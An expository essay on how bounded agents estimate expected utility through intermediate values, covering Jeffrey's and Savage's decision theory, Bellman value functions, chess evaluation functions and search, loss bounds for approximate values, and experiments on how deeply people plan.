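# How bounded agents estimate expected utility through intermediate values such as wealth, status and position

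## What does it mean to put a value on something that is only a step?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. The standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Hardly anyone can follow this rule by tracing an action through to everything it may lead to. People and programs mostly judge an action by a nearer situation, such as holding a better job or a strong position on a chessboard, and use the value of that situation to estimate the utility of what will follow. The theory behind such estimates dates largely from the 1950s and 1960s, and much of it concerns when this shortcut gives the same answer as the full calculation.

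If an act *a* can lead to outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU(a) = Σᵢ P(oᵢ | a) · u(oᵢ)

where P(oᵢ | a) is the probability of the outcome given the act, and u(oᵢ) measures how much the agent wants that outcome. Utility is not money. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of the book that gave the theory its best-known axioms, retells an example from the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. A pauper comes by a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. The average payout is 10,000 ducats, yet he would be no fool to sell the ticket for 9,000. Nor is utility the same as pleasure. In the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* the word covers whatever moves the agent, moral commitments included, so a mother who takes on hardship for her children may be maximising utility like anyone else.

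These numbers must measure how much better one outcome is than another, as well as rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with two even gambles, one between prizes numbered 2 and 4, the other between prizes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers only rank the prizes, 5 could just as well be 10, and the second gamble would then have the higher average, 5 against 3. Theorists fix the spacing with lotteries. If someone finds a holiday in Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's value is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Likewise, to weigh a step such as a promotion against what they would risk or give up for it, agents must know how much better it is than no promotion.

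Terminal value is the worth that something has for an agent apart from what it leads to. Instrumental value is the worth it has because of what it leads to. A person who wants a hammer in order to hang a picture gives the hammer instrumental value, and would stop wanting it if they learned that the wall was concrete. Wanting a headache to end usually needs no further purpose. Many things have both kinds of worth, and how much an agent values them then depends on belief as well as desire. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent who cares about only two things, being free from pain and being admired. Being admired without pain has utility 5, being admired in pain 1, being neither admired nor in pain 0, and being in pain without admiration −5. These four utilities stay fixed, but the utility of pain itself depends on the chance *q* that pain comes with admiration. It equals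 6*q* − 5, which is −4.4 when *q* is 0.1 and 0.4 when *q* is 0.9.

### Too many paths

An agent with *b* choices at each step of a *d*-step plan has b^d paths to examine, so ten choices over ten steps make ten billion paths. Chance increases the number of possibilities further. If the world can be in any of 100 states at each of ten moments, as in an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, there are 100¹⁰ possible histories, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need over three thousand years. People have far less capacity than such a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work that puts the figure nearer four.

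A bounded agent has limited time, memory or knowledge, so it cannot compute all the consequences of its actions. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who wanted a theory of choice suited to the information and computing power that organisms actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Savage's example of the difficulty, in which a person must bet on a remote digit of π. Strictly applied, expected utility theory requires that person to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

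Expected utility can still be the right standard for bounded agents, because the rule concerns which act to choose, not how to find it. An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a walker who can turn left, turn right, or sit down and calculate which turn is better. If calculating lowers utility at all, taking the better turn immediately is better than calculating first. The walker may not know which turn is better, but a habit or rule of thumb that takes little effort and usually leads to the better turn can do well by the standard of expected utility. A stored value for an intermediate state is one such device.

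### The promotion

Suppose that a person's life can turn out in one of three ways, with utilities 10, 4 and 0, and that a promotion changes the odds.

| | Chance of 10 | Chance of 4 | Chance of 0 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Not promoted | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

The last column is the expected utility of each row. Suppose the person is considering a difficult project that would raise the chance of promotion from 0.3 to 0.5. Expected utility would rise from 4.38 (0.3 × 6.2 + 0.7 × 3.6) to 4.90 (0.5 × 6.2 + 0.5 × 3.6), so the project is worth taking on unless the effort lowers utility by more than 0.52.

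The long way round gives the same result. The project moves the chances of the three lives from 0.29, 0.37 and 0.34 to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and averaging the utilities over those chances yields 4.38 and 4.90 again. But the person never needed the three lives. The two stored values were enough, and they price every other act that bears on the promotion as well:

EU(a) = 3.6 + 2.6 × P(promotion | a)

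An evening course that raises the chance of promotion to 0.4 gives an expected utility of 4.64, and a quarrel with the director that cuts it to 0.1 gives 3.86. Using stored values saves little calculation in this toy case, but in a real career the possible consequences of a promotion branch out over decades, and the person still needs only two stored values. They may have learned these values by watching colleagues, and may be unable to say which possible lives and probabilities the values summarize.

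The shortcut requires the act to affect the person's life only through the promotion. In probability terms, the promotion must screen off the act, which means that once we know whether the person got promoted, knowing what they did to pursue it doesn't help us predict how their life will go. For example, an open window is a sign of people in the street, because both go with warm days, but someone who already knows it is warm learns nothing about the street from the window. If the project would wreck the person's health, the condition fails and 4.90 is too high. The calculation also leaves out any liking or dislike for the work itself, which would need its own term.

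### Jeffrey's averages

What kind of thing is the 6.2? On one view it is a forecast about utility, and only the 10, the 4 and the 0 are the real article. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* appeared in 1965, drew no such line. In his theory desires attach to propositions, such as "I get promoted" or "it rains tomorrow", and so do beliefs. Acts are propositions too, ones that the agent can make true. If a proposition *p* can come true in several mutually exclusive ways p₁, p₂ and so on, its desirability is

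Des(p) = Σᵢ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

The value of a step *p* is the average utility of the ways *p* could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that *p* is true. Adding the utilities instead would imply that someone equally pleased by a picnic in either of two parks should be twice as pleased to hear that it will be in one or the other. The probabilities are conditional on *p* because otherwise every unlikely proposition would have a value close to zero. In an exercise from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person wants to win the lottery in order to travel the world. Winning and travelling has utility 10, winning and staying at home has utility 0, and the chance of travelling after a win is 0.9. Winning therefore has utility 9, however unlikely a win is.

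The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the ways a proposition can come true include uncertain prospects that divide further, as well as final outcomes. Jeffrey's theory therefore has no separate category of "expected" desirability, and it measures the desirability of a whole life, a promotion and an evening course on one scale. I think instrumental value is best understood as the same quantity as terminal value, measured over a coarser description.

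Jeffrey's rule also makes it easy to see where a bounded agent cuts a corner. Applied in full, it gives

Des(project) = Des(project and promoted) · P(promoted | project) + Des(project and not promoted) · P(not promoted | project)

This equation holds without any special condition because each term on the right still includes the project. The agent with two stored values uses "promoted" in place of "project and promoted". The simplified choice is sure to agree with the full one if that substitution changes nothing for any available act. Screening off, together with indifference to the work itself, guarantees that it changes nothing.

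The value of a step also has to be revised when beliefs change, because the 6.2 is an average over beliefs. In another exercise from the same notes, a person wants to be invited to a party, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again on hearing that there will be free beer. The person's ultimate goals need not have changed. Likewise, a promotion into a department that is about to close may be worth much less than 6.2, and an agent that keeps only the number, without the reasons for it, will have trouble knowing when to revise it.

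### Savage's small worlds

Savage separated what an agent wants from what it is unsure about. In his theory, outcomes have utilities, states of the world have probabilities, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. For this to work, the description of an outcome has to include everything that affects how good it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of lemonade, which is better on a hot day than on a cold one. "I drink lemonade this weekend" is therefore too incomplete to count as an outcome. Adding "in hot weather" brings it closer, though who I drink it with may also matter.

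Savage accepted that, taken to the limit, this reasoning extends to a whole life. *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (Modica, 1991) quotes him as saying that, in the ideal case, "a person has only one decision to make in his whole life", which is how to live. Savage thought this grand decision highly unrealistic. Actual people use small worlds, which ignore some of the distinctions between states, and he hoped that a well-chosen small world would reproduce the grand world in miniature.

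In a "small world", a simplified version of a decision problem, each outcome treated as final is a gamble in the fuller problem. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer. To put a utility on buying a new car, a buyer has to judge, at least implicitly, how likely he is to lose his licence or fall too ill to drive, because the value of owning the car depends on such later events.

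For the small world to give the right choice, its probabilities must match those of the fuller problem, and each consequence must be worth the same, on average, in every small-world state in which it can occur. Suppose the promotion's value of 6.2 is an average of 7 if the firm thrives, which has probability 0.8, and 3 if it founders, which has probability 0.2. Staying in the old job is worth 3.6 either way. A colleague offers a deal that brings the promotion only if the firm founders, since the senior staff will then have left. Using the stored value of 6.2, the deal is worth 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 6.2 = 4.12, which is better than staying. Using the correct value for a failing firm, it is worth 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.48, which is worse. In Jeffrey's terms, "promoted" and "promoted by this route" have different desirabilities, so the two accounts impose much the same requirement.

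*A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) reports that Savage later said his section on small worlds reflected his awareness of this problem, in particular of the assumption that consequences have the same utility in every state. The assumption is fairly safe for lotteries, because the number drawn normally has no bearing on the rest of a person's affairs, so a prize is worth the same whichever ticket wins it. It is less safe for careers and marriages, where the events that decide the outcome can also change how much it is worth. Savage also admitted that his account could not be verified "without taking the grand world much too seriously", and *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) reports that he called it "preposterous" to use his theory outside a small world.

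Savage held that considerations left out of a model are still there implicitly, so spelling them out cannot change the choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) rejects this, arguing that more detail can change the choice and that agents should start with a small model and enlarge it as they go. The deal with the colleague seems to support that view, since one extra fact about the firm reversed the verdict. A defender of Savage could reply that anyone who valued the deal at 4.12 had been inconsistent from the start. That is true, but it doesn't help a person who had no time to check. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argued more generally that an analysis by expected utility is an argument from analogy with a gambler in a game of chance, and that the analogy is sometimes poor.

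Modica offers the most usable correction. His agent suspects that its model leaves something out, so it ranks a good result above a plan that appears to guarantee it. To value the plan, the agent starts at a neutral point and moves a fraction of the way toward the value of the result. The more it trusts its model, the closer that fraction is to 1. With a neutral point of 4 and a fraction of 0.8, a plan that looks certain to bring a promotion worth 6.2 is worth 5.76. By the same rule, a plan that seems certain to end badly is valued slightly above the bad result.

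### Reward and value

So far there has been only one step between the act and the life that follows. Most plans have many steps, and good or bad things happen along the way. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn from the results of their actions, has terms for describing such plans. Reward is the signal the agent receives at one moment. Value is the total reward it can expect from that moment on. A policy, written π, is a rule for what to do in each state.

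Let r(s) be the reward in state *s*, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of whatever comes later. A history of states is then worth r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + … and so on. Everything after the first term is γ times a sum of the same form that starts one step later. Averaging over the possible next states turns this observation into the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

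V^π(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V^π(s′)

The value of a state under a given policy is the reward there plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next. This is an average like Jeffrey's, with a term added for the reward received along the way. It assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and that the value of a history is the discounted sum of the rewards at each step.

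Reward and value can favor different choices. Suppose the first year after the promotion is miserable, with a reward of −1, while a year in the old job brings 0.5, and that the 6.2 and the 3.6 now measure what follows that year. With γ at 0.9, the value of being promoted is −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58, against 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.74 for staying. An agent that compared values would therefore accept the promotion, even though comparing rewards would lead it to stay. A less patient agent, with γ below about 0.58, would stay on either comparison.

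The π in the equation is easy to overlook. A state has no value by itself, only a value given how the agent will act afterwards. The 6.2 presupposes someone who makes something of the new post. If the same person would coast, and the chances of the three lives became 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the promotion would be worth 4.2, and the difficult project would gain 0.12 where it gained 0.52 before. It is common to replace the policy with the best available action at each step:

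V*(s) = r(s) + γ · maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′)

This gives the value of a state for an agent who will choose perfectly from then on, but the agent in question often won't. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a drinker who, while sober, prefers one drink to none or two, but often wants another after the first. If he orders as the evening goes on, the first drink quite possibly has the value of an evening with two drinks rather than one.

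The equation removes most of the computation needed to look ahead, at least in small problems. With 100 states, ten actions and ten steps, an agent can start at the last step and work backwards, storing a value for each state. This takes about a million multiplications, whereas listing every possible history of states would mean listing 100¹⁰ of them. But the agent still has to store a value for every state, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that even these simplifications are generally not enough in practice. Chess has far too many positions to store a value for each one, so a chess program has to estimate the value of positions it has never stored.

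## How can a program judge a chess position without playing the game out?

Chess has no dice and no hidden cards, so with best play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. In principle a program could find out which by following every line of play to the end and working backwards. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a machine checking a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move this way. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves can be played in about 10¹²⁰ ways. The machine also could not store the right move for each of the roughly 10⁴³ positions.

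In some games, a player can use a formula to work out who is winning without playing the game out. Shannon gives the example of Nim, in which players take matches from piles. When the pile sizes are written in binary, one above another, the player about to move will lose against correct play if every column has an even number of ones, as with piles of one, two and three matches (01, 10 and 11). Shannon doubted that anyone would find such a formula for chess, and proposed an approximate one instead, known as an evaluation function. His program would look a few moves ahead, score the positions it reached with this function, and choose its move from those scores. Looking ahead in this way is called lookahead or search.

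### Shannon's formula

Shannon's example, given "only for illustrative purposes", is

f(P) = 200·ΔK + 9·ΔQ + 5·ΔR + 3·(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5·(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1·ΔM + …

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend. M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The king's weight is 200 so that losing the king outweighs everything else combined.

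Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn. White's material lead is 5 − 3 − 1 = 1. If Black also has one isolated pawn, White gains 0.5, and if White has 35 legal moves to Black's 30, White gains another 0.5. The total is +2, the same score as for a lead of two pawns.

The piece weights are the ones chess players commonly used, while the 0.5 and the 0.1 were Shannon's own rough guesses. He thought all such rules were generalisations from many games, with only statistical validity, and that one could probably find a counterexample to any of them. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) describes the same difficulty in psychological terms. A skilled player's concepts are subtle and complex, and a programmer has to reduce them to their simplest form, such as a count of legal moves for the concept of freedom.

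### Carrying the scores back

The program applies the formula to the positions at the end of its search, then uses those scores to work back to the current position. It assumes that White picks the move with the highest score and Black picks the reply with the lowest. This procedure is called minimax. In the tree below, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest score for each White move comes from Shannon's diagram, and the other six scores are invented.

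| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +2, +3 | +1 |
| B | −7, +7, +9 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +5 | −6 |

White plays A, because B loses the equivalent of seven pawns against a competent opponent. B has the highest average score, 3 against 2 for A, and would be better against an opponent who replied at random. For a deeper search, the program repeats this procedure back to the current position, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

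Searching every line to the same depth is slow. Three moves by each side give about a billion positions, so the program would need more than 16 minutes per move even at a microsecond per position. Shannon therefore preferred a selective program, which would follow checks, captures and threats deeply and drop most quiet moves early.

In his appendix, he also argues that the evaluation function should measure advantages that last longer than the search can follow, such as a sound pawn formation or a rook on an open file. Forks, discovered checks and other short-lived threats are better left to the search, which can play them out.

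### What the score means

An exact evaluation of a chess position has only three possible values: win, draw or loss. Shannon imagines two perfect players who draw colours, after which one resigns or they agree a draw. A score of +2 would mean nothing for such players, because the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate next move. Fallible players can win easily when a queen ahead but may find it very hard when only a pawn ahead. The score is therefore best understood as an estimate, in units of a pawn, of the chance of winning for players who sometimes make mistakes. It depends on how they will play from that position, just as the value of a promotion depends on whether the person keeps working hard afterwards.

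Pawns are an awkward unit for measuring the chance of winning, because going from level to one pawn up surely changes that chance more than going from nine pawns up to ten. In chess this doesn't affect which move the program chooses, because minimax only compares scores to see which is higher. If a programmer replaced every score with its cube, the program would play exactly the same moves.

Unlike a chess program, a backgammon program must average over dice rolls. Its scores must therefore show how much better one position is than another, as well as which is better, for the same reason that utilities must.

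### How wrong can the estimate be?

A program can choose good moves even if its evaluation function is badly wrong, because its choice depends only on how the function ranks the available moves. For example, adding five pawns to the score of every position doesn't change which move the program picks. An error does harm only if it makes the program pick a worse move over a better one, and the loss is then the difference between their true values.

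Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, put a limit on the total cost, slightly tightening a result that Dimitri Bertsekas published in 1987. Their setting is the one with rewards and a discount factor γ. Suppose the estimated value of every state is within ε of its true value under perfect play, and the agent always takes the action that looks best one step ahead. Then, starting from any state, it loses at most

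2γε / (1 − γ)

compared with a perfect agent. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 1, that is 18.

The agent prefers a worse action only if it overrates the state that action leads to or underrates the state the better action leads to. Each error is at most ε, and both are discounted by γ because they concern the next state, so one bad choice loses at most 2γε. The agent may make another bad choice at the next step, so the largest possible loss L satisfies L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound. By the same argument, the agent never chooses wrongly if the best action is always better than the next best by more than 2γε, which is 1.8 here.

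Searching further ahead lowers the limit. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, treats a search of *h* steps as a search of one step that uses a better estimate, namely the result of searching the other *h* − 1 steps. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) notes that each exact step of search shrinks the error by a factor of γ. The better estimate is therefore off by at most γ^(h−1)·ε, and putting this in place of ε gives

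2γ^h·ε / (1 − γ)

For five steps the limit is about 11.8. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* has 1 − γ^h in the denominator, which would make the limit about 2.9. That smaller figure fits an agent that carries out all five steps of its plan before searching again, and so risks a misjudgement only once every five steps. A chess program searches again at every move and runs that risk each time, so the argument supports only the limit of 11.8 for chess. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) restates the smaller bound with extra terms for an agent whose model of the world is inaccurate or whose search is imperfect. A chess program at least has an exact model of the rules.

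Actual losses should be smaller than 18 or 11.8. To lose that much, the agent must overrate the wrong state by the full ε and underrate the right one by the full ε, and each mistake must lead to a state where the same thing happens again, without end. In practice, errors tend to be smaller than ε, and errors for similar states often have the same sign, in which case they cancel when the agent compares the states.

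Bertsekas gives a reason to expect a much smaller loss. In many problems, once the estimate is reasonably close, the loss shrinks roughly with the square of the error. His standard example is a control problem. With simple numbers, an agent at distance *x* from a target chooses a push *u* at each step, incurs a penalty of x² + u², and moves to x + u. The lowest possible total penalty is about 1.618x². If the agent's estimate is 62 percent too high, at 2.618x², and it looks one step ahead, it will incur about 1.650x², only 2 percent more than necessary. If the estimate is 6 percent too high, the excess is about 0.04 percent. In this problem, a slightly wrong estimate leads to a slightly wrong push. A chess program has to choose between distinct moves, so a small error usually does no harm but occasionally loses a game.

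Bertsekas also points out that, with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, a long enough search finds the best action however bad the estimate is. If the best action is always worth at least 0.5 more than the next best, γ is 0.9 and ε is 1, fourteen steps are enough. But few agents can search that far in a problem that matters.

One difficulty in applying the bound is that ε depends on the true values, which the agent doesn't have. Singh and Yee offer a substitute that the agent can measure. If searching one more step never changes an estimate by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). For example, if δ is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, ε is at most 1. Chess programs show this kind of instability. Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, observes that the move they rank first changes as the search deepens.

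The other difficulty is the discount factor, γ. When γ is low, a small loss can be misleading, as Singh and Yee warn. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away and γ is 0.9, that reward is worth about 0.005 at the start, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses almost nothing in discounted value. Chess has no discount, since a win on move 60 counts as much as a win on move 20, and the bound on the loss goes to infinity as γ approaches 1.

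Mastin and Jaillet report that similar bounds exist for undiscounted problems of fixed length, and Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, extended the analysis to minimax problems. In the simplest version for a game, each choice loses at most 2ε, where ε is the evaluation function's largest possible error. If that error is a tenth of a win, the bound over 40 moves is a loss of eight wins, but a player can lose at most one win in a game. The bound shows that small errors cause only limited losses in discounted problems, but it can't explain why chess programs play well.

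### The horizon effect

When a search stops at a fixed depth, the formula scores the final position without accounting for the moves that follow. In Shannon's example of a queen exchange, if the search stops just after White captures, White appears to be a queen ahead, although Black will recapture at once.

A worse problem arises when the program can delay a loss past the point where its search stops. Suppose its bishop is trapped and the opponent will capture it in two moves, a loss of 3 points. The program finds that it can first offer a pawn, which the opponent must stop to take. The search then ends with the bishop still on the board, so the loss appears to be 1 point, and the program gives up the pawn. On the next turn the bishop is still trapped, and the program offers another pawn for the same reason. It eventually loses both pawns and the bishop, 5 points in all. Programmers call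 this the horizon effect. It occurs when a loss is unavoidable, the search stops at a set depth, and a delaying move gives up less than the loss it postpones.

The usual remedy, now called quiescence search, is to stop only at quiet positions. Shannon described an early version using a function g(P), which equals 1 if a piece of lower value attacks some piece, if some piece has more attackers than defenders, or if a check is available, and 0 otherwise. The program would continue along a line until g(P) was 0, going at least two moves deep and never more than about ten. In the example above, it would detect the attack on the bishop, search a little further, and find that giving up the pawn gained nothing. *The historical development of computer chess and its impact on artificial intelligence* reports that most programs search to a quiescent position, also known as "Turing dead", before they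 evaluate material and other features.

Quiescence search still has a horizon. A pawn that will become a queen in eight moves, or a king's defence that is slowly weakening, may involve no captures or checks for a long time, so a position can pass Shannon's test when it is already lost. A long enough series of threats can also continue past the ten-move limit. A programmer can widen the test, but searching extra positions leaves less time for the rest of the tree.

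### When deeper search makes the choice worse

In some games, searching deeper can make a program play worse, a failure called minimax pathology. Taking the highest and lowest of many noisy scores tends to select the scores that are wrong, rather than averaging out the noise.

An invented game shows how. Every position offers two moves, there are no draws, and chance alone decides which final positions are won, independently of one another. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If *p* is the chance that a position is won for the player to move, then p = 1 − p² keeps that chance the same at every level, which makes *p* about 0.618. The evaluation function labels each position as won or lost, and one label in ten is wrong, at random. When exactly one of the two moves wins, the program finds it this often:

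| Search depth (single moves by either side) | Chance of finding the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 5 | 81% |

A position is lost only if both moves from it fail, so a program that searches one level down recognises a lost position only if it labels both of the next positions correctly. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so the error rate for lost positions rises from 10 to 19 percent. For won positions it falls to about 7 percent, because a single correct label is often enough. The average of the two error rates is about 13 percent, and searching further levels raises it more.

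This requires the values of neighbouring positions to be unrelated, which is hardly true of chess. A side that is a rook ahead will usually still be a rook ahead two moves later. Suppose that in the invented game a good move stays good and a bad one stays bad, whatever the players do next. A search of depth 3 then examines four positions after each move, all with the same true value. The program now rejects a good move only about 2 percent of the time and accepts a bad one about 4 percent of the time, so it finds the winning move in 97 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent before. Because the four labels work like repeated measurements of one quantity, minimax no longer magnifies the errors.

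Real games fall somewhere between these extremes. A chess program's errors are also related, since a formula that undervalues some pawn formation will do so in every position where the formation appears. Deeper search can't correct such an error until it reaches a position where the formation wins or loses something the formula does count. But some lines end in checkmate within the search, and their scores are exact. Practical results in chess strongly favour depth. Bertsekas reports the current belief that the leading programs owe their success mainly to long lookahead and less to their trained evaluators.

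### How current engines evaluate

Chess engines kept to Shannon's plan for decades, with many more terms and weights tuned on large collections of games. Most leading engines now use a neural network in place of the hand-written sum. Stockfish adopted one in August 2020. Its network is small, and since a move changes only a few squares, the engine can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes evaluation fast enough for a very large search. Leela Chess Zero uses a much bigger network that estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and also helps select which moves to search. It follows the design of AlphaZero, whose network learned from games against itself.

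These networks still need the search. AlphaZero's network can pick a move instantly without looking ahead, but Bertsekas notes that a player built that way is too inaccurate to use directly, and that the same network plays far better with a long search. Regan lists Stockfish 16 at 3544 on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength, where about 2800 is world championship level for humans. Engines are rated mostly on games against other engines, so the gap is only a rough guide, but nobody disputes that they are stronger than the best humans.

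## Do people plan by looking a few steps ahead and then estimating?

When people solve small problems with several steps, they seem to search a short way ahead, though experiments differ on whether they then estimate the rest or ignore it. A chess engine's code shows how far it searches and how it scores the positions it reaches, but psychologists can't inspect human planning this way, so they mostly study it indirectly. They give people a problem, write programs that solve it in different ways, and check which program best predicts people's choices. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common programs of this kind search a tree of possible actions.

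### Stopping at a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two buttons, which led to two other boxes. Each move had a fixed payoff, which was a gain of 140 or 20 pence, a loss of 20 pence, or a much larger loss. The volunteers practised until they knew the map, then had to find the best sequence of two to eight moves. The longest problems had 256 possible sequences.

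The large loss was 70 pence for one group, 100 for another and 140 for a third, and a gain of 140 came after it. People in the 140 group could ignore everything after the large loss at no cost, because an equally good route always avoided it. In the other two groups, ignoring what came after the loss cost money.

A program that searched every sequence to the end matched 77 percent of the volunteers' choices. Huys and colleagues got a better match by assuming that people stop searching with some probability at each step and count everything beyond that point as zero. Suppose a loss of 70 comes before a gain of 140. The two moves together are worth 70 pence, but someone who stops at the loss with probability *p* values them on average at

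−70 + (1 − p) · 140

which is below zero once *p* is above a half. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after the large loss than after other moves. It was also about the same in all three groups, although stopping there cost two of them money. Huys and colleagues call this pruning and regard it as a reflex. Volunteers with more symptoms of low mood pruned more, though none of them was clinically depressed.

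A simple dislike of losses doesn't explain the pattern. A person would have to feel a loss of 100 as a loss of 240 for that loss, followed by a gain of 140, to look as bad as losing 100 alone. The volunteers weighted large losses only about 1.4 times as heavily as gains of the same size, and pruning still improved the predictions after the researchers allowed for this extra weight.

Pruning also depended on where the loss came. Volunteers in the 70 group accepted the loss when it came early in a three-move problem, but tended to avoid it when the same three moves ended a five-move problem. A fixed chance that people stop looking ahead at each step can produce this difference, because they are more likely to stop before reaching a distant gain.

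Huys and colleagues also tested whether people, like a chess program, estimate the value of the part they haven't searched. They added a learned average value to the model for the box where the search stopped, but the model didn't fit the choices any better. These volunteers looked a few steps ahead, but the study found no sign that they estimated the rest.

### Planning until habit takes over

In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) had thirty students make two choices in a row, each between two pictures. The first choice led to one of two intermediate states, and the second led to one of four end states, only one of which held a point. Each picture led to its usual destination 70 percent of the time and to a rare one otherwise. The point stayed in one end state for about five trials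 and then moved to another at random. Since students could win only at the end, a student who looked one step ahead and counted the rest as zero would have no reason to prefer either picture in the first choice.

Keramati and colleagues proposed that people work out the first *k* steps and then add a habitual value, which summarises the rewards that earlier choices in that state brought:

Q(a) = r₀ + γ·r₁ + … + γ^(k−1)·r₍k−1₎ + γ^k · Q_habit

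Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards the person foresees, and γ is the discount factor. The equation has the same form as a chess program's search, with the habitual value in place of the evaluation function. When *k* is 0 the person acts from habit alone, and when *k* is 2 they plan this task to the end. When *k* is 1 they consider which intermediate state each picture is likely to lead to, and rely on stored values after that. The three depths predict different first choices on the trial after a win:

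| Moves on the winning trial | Plans both steps | Plans one step, then habit | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

In the second row, the winning end state is easier to reach through the other intermediate state, so someone who plans both steps switches pictures. Someone who plans only one step chooses the same picture again to get back to the intermediate state that just paid off.

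Half the students had two seconds for each choice and half had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and one-step planning fitted the first choice best, with no role for pure habit. One-step planning had more weight in the hurried group. At the second choice, where the only possibilities are planning and habit, habit had a weight of 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the two-second group.

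The evidence is suggestive, but each group had only 15 students. The hurried students showed the one-step pattern more strongly after wins, but the groups didn't differ after trials without a win. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, researchers also disagree about how to interpret the two-step task that Keramati and colleagues adapted. Some argue that a sophisticated form of habit can look like planning in that task, and others that planning with a mistaken idea of the task can look like habit.

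The two experiments are compatible. Every move between the six boxes won or lost something, so a person could compare routes without estimating the value of the part they hadn't searched. A stored average would also have been a poor estimate of a box's value, because that value depended on how many moves were left.

### Looking further with practice

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game that leaves room for much longer plans. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. Like Shannon's program, the researchers' model of a player scores positions with a weighted sum, in this case of patterns that could grow into four in a row. It searches the most promising lines first and drops those that score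 badly. To reproduce human mistakes, the researchers added random noise to the scores and made the model overlook some patterns on each move.

Forty people played against each other. After the researchers fitted the model to some of a person's moves, it predicted 41 percent of the rest, far more than random guesses among the empty squares would. They compared it with 22 alternatives and found that it needed the pattern scores, the search and the oversights to predict people's choices. The squares the model visited in its search also correlated at 0.54 with the squares that players looked at, in a test of ten players using an eye tracker. This is useful evidence about how people search, because a model could predict moves well without searching as people do.

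Another thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. The researchers measured planning depth as the length of the line of best play in the model's search. Depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. The players gained 90 Elo points on average. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of those points and fewer oversights for 46. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth grew by about one move over a hundred games.

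The estimated depth of four to six moves is greater than players usually report, partly because the model often keeps searching after this has stopped affecting its choice. When the researchers added a rule to end the search earlier, the estimates fell, but depth still grew with practice. Beginners may plan quite differently. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* argues that people reason about unfamiliar games using quick, shallow simulation. It contrasts this with an expert model that searches about five moves deep and has a more sophisticated evaluation function.

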